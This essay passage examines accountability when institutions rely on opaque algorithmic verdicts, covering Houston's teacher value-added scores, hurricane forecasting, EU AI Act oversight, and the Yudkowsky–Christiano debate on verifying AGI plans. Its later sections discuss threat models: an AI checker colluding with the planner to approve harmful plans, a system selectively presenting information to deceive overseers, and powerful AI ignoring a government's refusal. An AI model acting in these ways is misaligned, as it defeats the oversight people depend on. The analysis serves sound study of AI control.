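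An opaque system could also pass Smith's test. If the district gave a teacher all the data and a working copy of the program, she could run it again, much as a second laboratory retests a sample. She would find out whether the program gives her score on correct data, but not whether the score is a fair judgement of her teaching. Rerunning the program would also not answer the complaint that a teacher at −2.01 got a worse rating than one at −1.99, a difference the teachers' expert considered meaningless.

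### Answering for the decision to rely on a verdict

The Houston district admitted that it had never checked or audited the scores, or hired anyone else to do so. Its officials could be asked why they were ending careers based on unchecked scores, even though none of them could have explained why a particular teacher scored −2.01.

Someone who relies on a verdict can answer many questions without knowing the grounds for it. She can say how well the system has done on similar cases, who tested it, whether the data were right, what would have made her disregard the verdict, and what she planned to do if it was wrong.

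Hurricane forecasters routinely decide which models best fit a particular storm and blend their forecasts. They do this because individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, according to Dan Brown, head of operations at the National Hurricane Center, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Forecasters also study live data from aircraft and satellites to establish the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm does not do.

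According to the 2026 scores, the specialists would have made smaller track errors at five days if they had copied DeepMind's model. But the center accepts some loss of accuracy to avoid forecasts that swing back and forth every six hours, because officials use them to order evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were substantially lower than the center's, but its forecasts jumped about while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecasts had settled on the right track sooner. The center can defend its preference for steadiness, and critics can look up how much accuracy it gives up.

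They can do so because the specialists have scores too. Where nobody scores the people, blame can push them to follow the system every time, even when they think it is probably wrong. An official who wrongly follows a program can point to its record, but she has no such excuse if she wrongly overrides it. A forum could weaken this pressure by judging her overrides together. Suppose she overrode 40 verdicts out of 1,000, and later evidence showed that 25 of the overrides were right and 15 were wrong. If the mistakes were about equally serious, her judgement helped, and the forum should not punish her for one of the 15.

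According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the Act will also require deployers of systems covered by Article 86 to provide competent human oversight from December 2027. Such oversight can exist in the rules but not in practice. The Houston district argued that an officer hearing a teacher's case was free to disregard her score. Smith replied that it "beggars belief" that an officer would do so, since the district itself used the score to identify ineffective teachers.

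Even a conscientious person can answer only for her own choice. Suppose a hospital tested its program thoroughly and entered the right data, but the program was still wrong about one patient. Everyone may have acted properly, yet nobody can tell the patient why she had the operation. Punishing the doctor would be unfair. The hospital could still pay compensation, because a duty to repair harm need not depend on fault, but the patient would still have no explanation for the mistake.

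### Limits on what people use the verdicts for

The Houston case ended in a settlement. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a statement by the American Federation of Teachers, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. SAS did not have to reveal its program, and the district could still use the scores for other purposes.

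European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

These limits make sense because the cost of a mistake matters as much as its probability. If 3 per cent of verdicts are wrong and each mistake costs £100 to undo, the average loss is £3 per verdict. If each mistake is permanent and costs £1 million, the average loss is £30,000. A school could safely use an untestable score to decide which lessons an inspector should visit first, because if the score wrongly flags a good teacher, the inspector's visit corrects the mistake. The visits would also show how often the scores are right.

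But the stakes can rise even if the rule stays the same. The president of the Houston teachers' union named 12 members who had lost their contracts over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or moved to other posts without termination proceedings, so a safeguard that applied only to those proceedings would not have covered them. Similarly, losing one €10 phone contract is a small matter, but if every company buys the same credit score, CK may be unable to get a phone at all.

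People can also limit a system to questions whose answers can come with a checkable certificate, such as a formal proof in mathematics. An engineer might ask for a bracket design and a proof that it can carry a certain load according to a stated physical model. She could then check the proof instead of trusting the system's opinion that the design is good. But the proof covers only the stated loads and model, so a person still has to consider whether they leave out anything important, such as wind or rust.

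Both kinds of limit have drawbacks. At the error rates assumed earlier for the hospital's program and its doctors, not using the program for irreversible operations would mean 70 more wrong decisions in every 1,000. The limits are easiest to justify where a slower or less accurate method does little harm.

### Plans that happen only once

A government might ask a superhuman system for a plan to prevent a war. The government would have no series of similar wars on which to score such plans, it might be unable to undo a failure, and nobody could define success formally enough for a program to prove that the plan would achieve it.

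In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that people could not check a plan from an artificial general intelligence (AGI) if much depended on it. He focuses on "pivotal acts", single actions large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. He argues that people cannot already perform such an act, so a system that found one would be using facts they do not know. They could not work out from their own knowledge what its plan would do. The plan would also take effect through the whole world, which nobody fully understands. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

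His example is an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could not have seen from the design why the air would come out cold, because they did not know the physics it relies on. They could have built one and felt the air, though, so people can sometimes test a design they don't understand. But feeling the air would not have revealed slower effects. Some refrigerants that people used for decades turned out to damage the ozone layer.

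Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed AI debate, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He gives little argument for this, and says he is stating most of his disagreements without any.

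Christiano objects to pivotal acts because he thinks AI could reduce the danger through many contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating the risks convincingly, so no single act would have to be decisive. He also expects early powerful systems to learn from small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects. People could then check each piece of a project and see the results as they came in. Suppose a plan has 20 steps that must all work, and a reviewer is 98 per cent sure of each. If the risks are independent, she can be only about 67 per cent sure of the whole plan. If she can stop after any step that fails, the failure does much less harm.

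The best guess in a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, is that its author and Christiano have different expectations about AI mainly because Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify. A reader objected that this misdescribes Christiano's views. The discussion of the post also suggests that people think verifying is easier than solving because they have in mind problems in NP, which are easy to verify by definition. Nobody has shown that "Will this plan prevent a war?" is in NP, or even stated the question precisely enough to find out. Outside NP, verifying can be harder. For example, a programmer can avoid security holes by using only methods she knows are safe, but a client who receives unfamiliar code has to rule out every possible hole.

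The Riemann proof was far easier to check than to find, but nobody has managed to check move 37, so which side is right depends on the question. Yudkowsky's claim is too strong if it covers every important plan, because a reviewer doesn't have to foresee all of a plan's effects if she can limit the harm it could do. The claim is much more convincing for plans that people cannot test, carry out in stages or reverse. Christiano himself accepts that some of the highest-level questions about AI will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because experience won't correct people in time.

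A second AI system might help find flaws in the first one's plan, as in a debate. Yudkowsky expects that sufficiently advanced systems could strike a deal instead, with the checker approving a harmful plan in return for a share of the gains. Nobody has observed a deal on that scale, but a government with only one chance to get the decision right could not wait for an example.

### Judgements of value

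Scores and certificates also fail when a verdict depends on what people should care about. Suppose a forecast gives a hurricane a 10 per cent chance of hitting a city. Evacuating would cost £100 million and would save 50 lives if the hurricane hit, so on average it would save five lives, at £20 million each. The record of past forecasts supports the 10 per cent, but nothing that happens later can show whether £20 million is too much to spend on saving a life.

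It is unclear how anyone could establish that a system is superhuman at such judgements, because there is no agreed way to tell who was right. Researchers could measure how well the system predicts what citizens would choose after long discussion, but accurate predictions would not show that it judges well, because the majority can still choose badly.

The city can keep the two parts of the verdict separate by having the system estimate the probabilities and elected officials decide what a life or an evacuation is worth. Residents can then dispute the officials' decision even if they can't forecast as well as the system. Some verdicts are harder to divide. If a system recommends one school curriculum over another, its predictions of what children will learn cover only certain results, and someone had to judge which results were important.

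### Refusing a plan without being able to assess it

Suppose a government has the final say over the plans of a system that acts on its behalf, but cannot tell the good plans from the bad. If 50 plans in 1,000 are bad and the government refuses 100 at random, it will stop about 5 bad plans and 95 good ones. Of the 900 that go ahead, about 45 will be bad, which is still 5 per cent. Refusing plans at random reduces the number of bad ones only because fewer plans go ahead.

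A government can reject any plan that requires secrecy, emergency powers or irreversible steps. This protects it from some large mistakes even if it understands nothing else about the plan. But it has to rely on the plan's description, and Yudkowsky warns that a system aware of its situation could choose what it shows people in order to deceive them.

People who can't judge a plan can still have the right to refuse it. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can refuse an operation, and the surgeon must accept her refusal even if it is a mistake. She has this authority because it is her body, not because she knows about medicine. Estlund similarly separates being in charge from being right. A government can have similar authority over what a system does in its name.

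The patient has two advantages that the government may lack. She can ask another surgeon, and if she refuses surgery, she is usually left with a condition she already knows. A government that has dismissed its own planners and faces a war if it says no can hardly use its right to refuse. Whoever drafts the options then has most of the influence over the outcome, even though the government signs the decision.

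The right to refuse is also useless if the system can ignore it. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over their future if there were incredibly powerful AI systems with the wrong aims. If the system does obey, a government can protect its right to refuse a plan by deciding in advance what it would do without it, and by keeping the people and equipment to do that.
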